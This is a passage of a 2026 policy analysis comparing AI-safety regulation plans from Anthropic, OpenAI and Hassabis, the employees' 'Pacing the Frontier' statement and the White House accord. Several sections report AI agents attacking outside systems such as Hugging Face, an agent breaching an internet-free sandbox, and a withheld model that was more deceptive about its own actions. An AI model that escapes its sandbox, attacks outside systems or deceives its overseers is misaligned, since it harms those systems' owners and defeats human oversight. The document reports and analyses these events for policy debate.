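Amodei's June essay compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the modern economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an airliner's design before the airliner can carry passengers. Companies would have to put frontier models through technical tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

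Anthropic (2026) published the details in a separate framework alongside the essay. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests adding a threshold based on capability later.

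Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a report at least every six months on the risk that remained after their safeguards. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, use the developer's most capable models and question its staff. The evaluator would then publish its view of whether the developer had judged the risks correctly, and the developer could redact only confidential information from that review. The government might rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one.

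Anthropic is less definite about who could block a model. It lists four grounds on which an agency might act:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

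The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Under some of the options, it would have to go to court first and could not rely on its own opinion of the risk.

The framework is therefore less strict than the essay, and Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could begin with a lighter version. The framework does not clearly require an evaluator to finish before each release, and the fourth ground concerns models "as deployed". The FAA, by contrast, does not let an airline carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until inspectors have finished their report. Congress could follow the framework closely without creating the agency that Amodei describes.

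### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI published its blueprint on the day Trump signed the order. The blueprint relies on CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Congress would make CAISI permanent and give it more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. OpenAI does not define "most capable", and would have policymakers set thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation.

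CAISI would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes, but it would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If a lack of staff or equipment caused CAISI to miss a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

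Ball thought this was reasonable. He argued, in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, that a civilian agency that did most of its testing in the open would be less likely to become a licensing office than the classified process in Trump's order. Mowshowitz doubted that even very large fines would be enough, and wanted the government to be able to force compliance.

The deadline sensibly protects against a slow agency, but it also makes the test depend on how well the government staffs CAISI. In June there was little reason to be confident about that. According to Ball, senior officials had recently fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and much of its staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work during the alarm over Mythos. A government that disliked the tests could avoid them without repealing them, by leaving CAISI short of staff and letting the deadlines pass.

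OpenAI also wants outside organisations, certified by CAISI, to assess the largest developers periodically. The assessments would start with how much AI is speeding up its own development and how companies use powerful models internally. An evaluation just before release would miss much of this.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis published his framework on 14 July, after both of the government's interventions. He proposes a body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Its board would include independent technical experts. The industry would probably provide most of its funding, because Hassabis thinks it would need a lot of money to hire leading researchers and pay for computing power.

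The body would use benchmark scores to identify "Frontier-class" models, which developers would at first submit voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, they would become compulsory for the American market. The tests could cover deception and attempts to get around safety controls, as well as biology and cybersecurity. The body would revise them perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass.

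Thirty days include about 21 working days, so a developer that allowed the full period would give evaluators slightly more than the 20 suggested in the field's voluntary standard. But "up to 30 days" also permits a much shorter review.

FINRA is an imperfect model for an AI body. It oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single firm pays for much of its budget or can easily dominate it. An AI body might have five or six large members and would depend on them for money and early access to their models. Federal supervision would have to be stricter than it is for FINRA.

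Competitors received this plan more warmly than the other two. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and Anthropic's Jack Clark called it "excellent". Nadella's praise puts Microsoft behind the general idea of an industry-funded tester, and Suleyman has separately called for disclosure to third parties, but neither statement makes clear whether Microsoft would accept a tester that could keep its models off the market. By August the White House was reportedly reviewing its own proposal for a FINRA-style regulator, which Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discussed in *Lawfare Daily*.

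### Where the plans differ

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The developer, then an independent evaluator or a government agency | CAISI, with periodic checks by certified outsiders | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| What triggers testing? | More than 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Being one of the "most capable" models; no figure given | Scores on benchmarks that the body keeps updating |
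| Who can say no? | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | Only the developer | At first only the developer; later the body, for the US market |
| Who pays? | Undecided; perhaps the government or a shared industry fund | Taxpayers for CAISI; developers for their yearly audits | Mostly the industry |
| What happens abroad? | Democracies coordinate their rules, share chips and deny them to adversaries | Democracies make their rules compatible, helped by their AI safety institutes | The tests can cover foreign models deployed in the US, and may grow into international standards |

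Altman's international proposal goes further than OpenAI's blueprint. In the Financial Times, he suggested a US-led forum, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Those that refused to meet its standards could lose access to frontier models and markets. The forum would have real leverage over countries that depend on American models, but less over China, which has its own.

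### A model that fails a biology test

Suppose a company with $3 billion in yearly AI revenue trains a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to release it on 1 March. In February, testers find that even with its safeguards on, the model helps beginners get much further through the steps for making a biological weapon than a search engine does.

Trump's June order might not apply to this model. The order's classified tests measure hacking ability, so a model that is excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

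Under the plan in Amodei's essay, the government would block the release until the company fixed the problem. Under the most cautious options in Anthropic's framework, the company might be able to start selling access on 1 March. The evaluator's report would give the agency grounds to sue, and a judge could then order the company to restrict access, perhaps within days if the law allowed emergency orders. The order would limit the damage from a closed model, but it would come too late if the company had published the weights. The agency might have no case if its own scientists thought the model dangerous but the company and the evaluator both considered the safeguards adequate.

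Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI might recommend that only vetted researchers get detailed answers about viruses. The company could ignore the advice and release the model on 1 March, as long as it published CAISI's findings and explained its decision. This would be embarrassing and legally risky, because after an attack, a company that had ignored a specific federal warning would find it hard to show that it had taken reasonable care. A court might well call it reckless. A would-be attacker could also learn from the published findings which model to use. OpenAI would forbid federal agencies to use frontier models that nobody has evaluated. Read literally, this would still let them use a model that did badly in its evaluation.

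Under Hassabis's plan, testing would be voluntary at first and mandatory later. In the voluntary period, the company could decline to submit the model, or submit it and release it despite the result. Once the tests became mandatory, the company could not deploy the model in the United States until it passed, though it could still sell it in countries without such a rule. Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become mandatory. That decision would probably matter more than anything else in his plan, because it would give the testing body the power to block deployment.

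Suppose a start-up with twelve employees spends $5 million on a specialised biology model with the same dangerous ability. Anthropic's plan would exempt the company because of its size. Under OpenAI's plan, the model would probably not count as one of the most capable. Hassabis's plan would cover it only if the benchmarks included biology and a high biology score was enough on its own. Newsom raised this problem when he vetoed SB 1047, and none of the three plans solves it.

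The example favours giving somebody outside the company the power to refuse. The main argument against this, made by people aligned with each party, is that politicians could misuse that power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026, predicted that Democrats would use model approvals to suppress what they regard as disinformation. The left-leaning Center for American Progress feared that Trump's officials might secretly demand changes to a model's answers, or approve one company's model while delaying a competitor's.

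Anthropic's safeguards are a reasonable answer to both. The agency could consider only the four risks, would have to treat equally capable models alike, and would face quick court review. A court could check whether officials had a permitted reason for refusing a model, whereas nobody outside the government could check the secret framework of August 2026. By November, Senate negotiators were working on a similar bill, according to a Reuters report relayed by Freedom Bunker. The bill would let the government block models it considered unsafe and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court.

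### OpenAI's appeal to Congress

On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned in December. Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wanted rules based on capability that would apply only to the handful of well-funded companies at the frontier. The rules would include common tests, independent assessments, cybersecurity standards and reports of serious incidents. Developers would also have to monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intentions.

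This was a reversal from 2025, when Altman opposed government approval before release and OpenAI asked California to accept the European code or a CAISI agreement in place of the state's own rules.

The change from June 2026 was smaller. The blueprint already included a mandatory evaluation, although OpenAI wanted to build up CAISI first. In September Lehane wanted Congress to act within months, and expected OpenAI to support bills it would not have written itself. He still referred Congress to the blueprint for the details, and he did not ask for anyone to have the power to block a model.

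He also announced OpenAI's support for four California bills.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks | Organisations that want the designation |
| AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency | Auditors |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children and teenagers use | Companies that offer such chatbots |
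| AB 1864 | Require screening under federal standards, as a safeguard against biological threats | Companies that make synthetic genes or the equipment for making them |

Only SB 1119 would place large direct duties on a company like OpenAI, which had recently launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with some of the same protections. AB 1864 is useful because it adds a check when someone tries to turn instructions into a physical weapon, whichever model the instructions came from, but it mainly burdens another industry. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could affect only whether Newsom signed them. Endorsing them earlier, when companies were still trying to amend them, would have been harder for OpenAI.

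Lehane attributed the change of mind to a recent jump in models' abilities. OpenAI also had other reasons to want a law. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, as The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted. Three senators were negotiating a bill, according to IAPP, and a company that supports legislation early has more influence over the text. OpenAI could have these motives and still be sincerely concerned about safety.

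### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks has argued most persistently that such plans would protect the companies proposing them. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In remarks reported by MRC Free Speech America (2026), he said that Anthropic might be acting out of ideology, but that the rules would still help big companies and create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome".

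His economic argument is about fixed costs. A developer needs lawyers, security staff, auditors and people to answer the evaluators' questions, and the bill is much the same whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. If all this cost $20 million a year, Anthropic, which in August 2026 was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on it. A start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend half.

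Waiting has a similar effect, because a large company can sell its existing models while a new one is under review, but a start-up with a single product has nothing to sell and still has to pay salaries. Sacks calls the proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects developers to wait in line while their Chinese competitors, who don't face the same rules, move ahead.

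Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column in support of Sacks, contrasts these costs with liability. A company pays for an audit before it has harmed anyone, whereas the damages it might owe grow with the harm its product does. A start-up with few customers would usually have little to fear from lawsuits, while Anthropic would have a great deal to fear. On this view, a leading company that asks for audits but not liability has chosen the form of regulation that hurts its competitors most.

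Sacks also expects a voluntary scheme to become compulsory. In July he outlined five conditions for an industry body to avoid capture, according to StationLM's podcast summary, *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*. By August he was calling Hassabis's idea a Trojan horse. In remarks quoted in Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026), he argued that regulators could hold open and closed models to the same standards, then shut out open ones because nobody can monitor or withdraw them after release. He also dismissed the "self-regulatory" label because the body would report to the government and approve models before release.

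Some of this is plainly correct, since Hassabis does intend the tests to become compulsory and compliance does get cheaper as companies grow. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune conceded the second point while defending regulation in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026). He argued that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, and that the public is better off with the rules even if large chains find them easier to follow. But a restaurant costs much less to open than a frontier AI company, so a city can lose a few and still have plenty of competition.

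Sacks's claim about liability is weaker. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending they needed an approval process that "supersedes product liability". But Anthropic's June framework had already proposed that obeying the federal rules should give a company neither immunity from lawsuits nor a presumption in its favour. OpenAI's blueprint also opposed blanket protection, although OpenAI had backed a partial shield in Illinois two months earlier. Liability also does little to deter a small developer if its model could cause far more damage than the developer could pay for.

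### How far an exemption answers it

Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier is the obvious reply to Sacks. Amodei gave a similar reply in an August post reported by Fortune (2026). He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, for example by asking for stricter tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones.

This is a complete answer for most start-ups, because a company that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model, or trains a modest model of its own, would have nothing to submit and no fee to pay. Sacks himself wrote in his September post that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and that their competitors "aren't even at the frontier". If he is right, a rule limited to the frontier would apply mainly to those two companies.

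It also depends on where the threshold is set. Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is low enough to include Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024. The revenue and spending tests would exempt small companies, but a large company could face all the duties for a model well behind the leading ones. Sacks therefore has some reason to suspect that Anthropic's rules would also restrict rivals that are trying to catch up, unless Congress adopted the lighter tests that Amodei says he favours for them.

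The exemption gives the least help to small developers about to reach the frontier, the companies that matter most for competition. Hassabis defines the frontier by performance, so a team that found a much cheaper way to train an excellent model would face the same tests as Google just as it became a serious competitor. He writes that the "Frontier Lab" label would carry prestige, but the team would still have to pay for a security department. Anthropic's spending threshold would exempt this team, but it would also leave a possibly dangerous model untested.

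Lawmakers can still reduce the cost to newcomers. If the largest companies funded the tests in proportion to their revenue, a newcomer would pay almost nothing. Hassabis does not say how he would divide the cost. OpenAI's plan is better on this point, because taxpayers would fund CAISI's evaluations and a legal deadline would limit how long companies wait for them.

Established companies could also influence the tests themselves, and an exemption would not prevent that. Hassabis proposes that the standards body at first develop its evaluations in consultation with the frontier developers. These developers know the most about the models, but they could steer the tests towards problems they have already solved. Anthropic's plan carries a similar risk if most qualified evaluators have ties to the companies, and Sacks has accused METR of having such ties.

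Townhall cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. The example is a good warning but not a close match for Amodei's plan. The board controlled routes and fares and could refuse a newcomer because it thought the market had enough airlines, whereas the FAA judges whether aircraft are safe. A regulator that could refuse a model only because of a specified danger would have much less room to protect established companies, as long as newcomers could challenge its decisions in court.

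Sacks is right that safety approval can still be slow. Amodei complains in the same essay that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulation, and he fears that AI will produce more drugs than the system can handle. Much of that time is spent on trials in patients, which AI models don't require, but an understaffed testing body could create long queues.

By June 2026, the market with which Sacks compares these plans, where developers need nobody's permission, no longer existed. The administration had taken Anthropic's models offline and delayed OpenAI's. Sacks defended the first decision the next day, saying that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Such negotiations favour large companies,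 which have lobbyists and can get meetings with senior officials. A start-up would have a better chance under published rules, with a deadline and a right of appeal, than under a secret framework.

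## July to September 2026: developers call for slower progress

The three summer plans dealt with how to test a model before release, but none limited how fast a developer could build the next one. On 28 July, two weeks after Hassabis published his plan, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to prepare in case such a limit becomes necessary.

### A request for the option to slow down

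In a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", the employees wrote that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Society might need to "buy time", they said, but nobody had the technical or governance tools to slow the whole frontier on purpose. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

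Business Standard noted that they did not say what the tools should look like. The tools would at least have to measure how fast each company was progressing and expose any company that broke an agreed limit.

Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

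*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories from the first day. It has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate that only about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. But the signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, also signed, as did Jacob Coxon, six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic. Mowshowitz noted that Musk's company was conspicuously missing.

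OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording. OpenAI left the timing open, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

### Why neither company slows alone

The signatories said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies, A and B, must each choose to slow down or race. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that company.

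| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets nothing by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 1, although both could have had 3 by slowing together.

Each company gains by breaking a promise to slow down, so a promise does not solve this problem, but a penalty can. If a regulator took 2 points from any company that raced, A would get only 2 points by racing against a rival that had slowed down, and would do better to slow down too.

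Executives who seriously fear the technology may face an easier problem. Suppose racing ahead alone is so dangerous that it is worth 2 to the winner instead of 4. Each company would then slow down if it were sure the other would too, but would still race if it had doubts. These companies need proof of each other's conduct more than they need a penalty, and outside evaluators could supply some of that proof.

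Companies can also use the argument as an excuse, because a company can slow down alone for a while. After OpenAI agents attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face, during tests in July, the company paused some of its frontier training and moved resources into safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The company said the pause lasted two weeks, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's *OpenAI призупинила навчання новітніх ШІ-моделей через втрату контролю над ними*. Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the level of risk at which OpenAI had pledged to stop development until it had better controls, but Nolan reported that the company had not confirmed this. A two-week pause sets a leading developer back only a little, whereas the signatories were worried about a delay long enough for a rival to overtake.

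### Why Amodei changed his mind

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, he gave two reasons for now wanting slower progress.

The first was the speed-up since the summer, which he put down to recursive self-improvement. A University of Cambridge paper published later that month included a figure from his company, Anthropic. The share of its in-house AI research and development that its AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between roughly March and August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026).

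Faster progress is a problem for safety because some safety work takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose researchers need six months to understand and correct a fault in a model. They can finish before the next generation if one arrives each year, but if one arrives every three months, the company will have trained two more by then, perhaps with the same fault and greater abilities. Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic who signed the July statement, wrote that safety teams already had to "sprint" every few months to prevent new risks.

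AI can speed up safety research too, which makes extra time more valuable. One commenter quoted by Mowshowitz used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents helped the best safety researchers. He now thinks another six months might decide the outcome.

Amodei's second reason was the July attacks. They did little economic damage and hurt nobody, but he thought more capable agents with a similar fault could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months a group of such agents might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

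The two reasons depend on each other. If capabilities were growing slowly, developers could treat the July attacks as a warning that did little harm and correct the fault before it became dangerous. Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months is a judgement, not a measurement, but Pachocki had expressed similar urgency days earlier. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

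### Three steps and one commitment

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order.

| Step | What it involves | Who was bound by the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's check safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Nobody |
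| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments | Nobody |

The only binding step does not slow development. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping to a limit, but Anthropic did not set itself one in September.

For the second step, Amodei preferred regulation that covers every US frontier company, including those that would not cooperate voluntarily. Because laws take time, he also wanted the companies to start setting standards together. This could be illegal, since American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Two companies that agreed to delay their next models might do so to protect the public, or to protect sales of their current models. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver for such agreements.

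Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. If Congress set the limits, the companies would not need an exemption, because they would be obeying a law rather than making a private agreement. An exemption is therefore useful mainly until a law exists. It should be narrow and temporary, and officials should be present when the companies meet. Without these conditions, the companies would have less reason to want the law.

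The third step has four levels of agreement between countries: first a ban on AI help with biological weapons, then testing of powerful models before release, then a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and finally a full pause. Amodei considers a full pause unlikely because it would be difficult to verify.

### What the other leaders endorsed

Altman had been moving in the same direction. On 11 September, the day before the essay, Bloomberg reported that he had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). In the reply to Amodei that contained his promise about evaluators, he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted by TheWrap. OpenAI had therefore gone from describing pacing as a future need to describing it as a present one in less than seven weeks. But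 Altman did not mention limits on progress or an agreement with China.

Musk's three-word reply did not endorse any particular step. Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto, but apparently made no promise about evaluators. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed with the aim, but only Altman promised to act. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* correctly said that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

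### OpenAI's September pause

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed another security incident during training. It abandoned the model involved and paused training in which its most capable models use tools, until it had fixed the flaw, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*. Some reports overstated this as a halt to the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

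OpenAI had already acted, without waiting for its rivals, but it alone would decide when it was confident enough to start again. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, asked whether the company would find the root cause or apply a quick fix and start again as soon as possible, and outsiders had no way to tell.

Three days later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was more deceptive about its own actions. Cancelling a nearly finished model is probably a better sign of caution than a pause of unknown length, because the company gives up sales.

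CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI still launched products after shelving the model. On 29 September, Altman introduced a new line of always-on agents called Dots and an upgraded version of a less advanced model. These launches are consistent with pacing, which lets development continue, and they show that customers might notice little when a company holds back a model.

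### At the Security Council

Amodei and Altman spoke to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. Amodei said that poorly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Both wanted countries to set safeguards and to keep the power of AI from concentrating in one company or country. Amodei's requests were more specific and matched the lower levels of his third step. He wanted governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

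AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that governments disagreed sharply in their replies. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the executives were right that the world could not leave the matter to them, and promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 when Britain leads it in 2027. France also wanted international regulation. Michael Kratsios, for the United States, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure".

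### The White House accord

Six days later, President Trump and six executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company because Altman was at its developer conference. The signatories agreed that every company training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

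- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that making the four layers law might later make sense. They promised to adopt the controls whether or not a law required them, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply.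 *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it.

None of the four layers limits how fast capabilities grow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

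AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argued that the signatories already had all these controls and had agreed to less than any of them had publicly demanded. The first claim probably overstates xAI's controls, since the company had launched Grok 4 in 2025 without a safety report. The second is true of Amodei, but not of Huang and Zuckerberg, who had played down the fear of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products. The accord begins with that principle, so it is closer to their position than to Amodei's. Amodei sounded unconvinced on the day, saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

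### Trump's refusal

Trump had rejected the case for a slowdown within three days of Amodei's essay. He called the fear of AI a "hoax" and said "whoever wins AI, wins". In a post quoted by Common Dreams, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On the morning of the accord, he promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

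The serious argument behind the slogan about winning is that slowing down risks a permanent loss if the first country to build a much more powerful AI gains a lasting advantage over all the others. In the payoff table, this raises the reward for racing alone and makes an agreement harder to reach. But the argument assumes that the winner would control what it had built. Trump did not answer Amodei's main worry, which is that a country could come first and lose control of its own systems.

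Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express replied by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued half a century ago that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and benefit from it. His argument explains why executives might ask for rules, but it does little to reassure people who suspect their motives.

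### China and the American lead

The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto, saw the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI, shut it out of global governance and preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony". At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against powers that seek "digital hegemony", without naming the United States. He urged countries to promote open-source models.

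The complaint has some basis, because Amodei wants to preserve the American lead and opposes a slowdown that would let Chinese developers overtake American ones. In the essay he repeated his July requests for chip controls and action against distillation. The Indian Express reported that he also wanted to close off China's remote access to foreign data centres and protect American models better against theft. He argued that a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. In his view, the lead makes it safe for the United States to slow down, and narrow agreements on matters such as biological weapons can come first because they serve both countries.

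This is a better answer to Americans who fear losing the race than to China, which would have to negotiate from a position the other side had deliberately weakened. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, but Raschka's comparison of public models put leading Chinese open models only about two to four months behind closed ones. Alberto thinks China is too far behind to threaten the Western lead. If he is wrong, a year's slowdown by American companies alone would exceed that lead several times over. The problem would be smaller if Chinese progress depends heavily on distilling American models, because slower American progress would then slow China too.

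The New Indian Express applied a mathematical model of a two-sided race to Amodei's plan. The model comes from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause since 2023. Its result depends on the gap between the sides, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be, and how sure anyone can be that the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the side behind sprints to catch up. According to the newspaper, that outcome disappears if the side behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it gets fewer chips. Yet Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing information with Beijing about incidents. A simple model cannot settle policy, but sharing this information would take little effort and deserves more attention than he gave it.

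Verification may be the harder problem. Amodei compares his speed limit to SALT, the agreements that capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside could tell the difference, so the third step would probably require China to accept something like the first.

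### Distrust of rules from the industry

Evan Greer of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future agreed that the executives' warnings deserved attention, but objected to letting the executives write the safeguards. She wanted legislators to listen to independent experts and affected communities. House Speaker Mike Johnson took nearly the opposite view, saying Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the industry. Representative Ted Lieu replied that by this reasoning Congress could never regulate medicine or aircraft.

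The writer Dave Karpf focused on Amodei's incentives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the competition and preparing to sell shares. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also thought Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks was weak. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, while a nonprofit evaluator can only report what it finds.

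Critics on the right, including Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and The American Conservative in *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, repeated the charge of regulatory capture. A slowdown does tend to benefit whoever is ahead, because it preserves the existing order.

Amodei's essay partly answers this criticism, since he asks for regulation that would bind his own company along with the others. "Self-policing" describes the White House accord better than it describes his plan. Alberto finds serious flaws in the plan but notes that Amodei called for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it. Karpf is still right about penalties, because until a law provides them, a company that agrees to pace itself can stop doing so whenever it likes.

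### Researchers who want more than pacing

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for over twenty years, thought the July statement was far too mild. Its signatories began by saying that a dramatically better future was possible but not guaranteed. Soares replied that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. The signatories wanted time to strengthen security and oversight, among other things, but Soares doubted that these measures could contain a system rapidly making itself more intelligent than people.

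Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the wording. He argued that the signatories had left the danger vague on purpose so that people with different fears could support the same preparations. The tactic worked, but it also let OpenAI endorse the statement without saying what would make a slowdown necessary.

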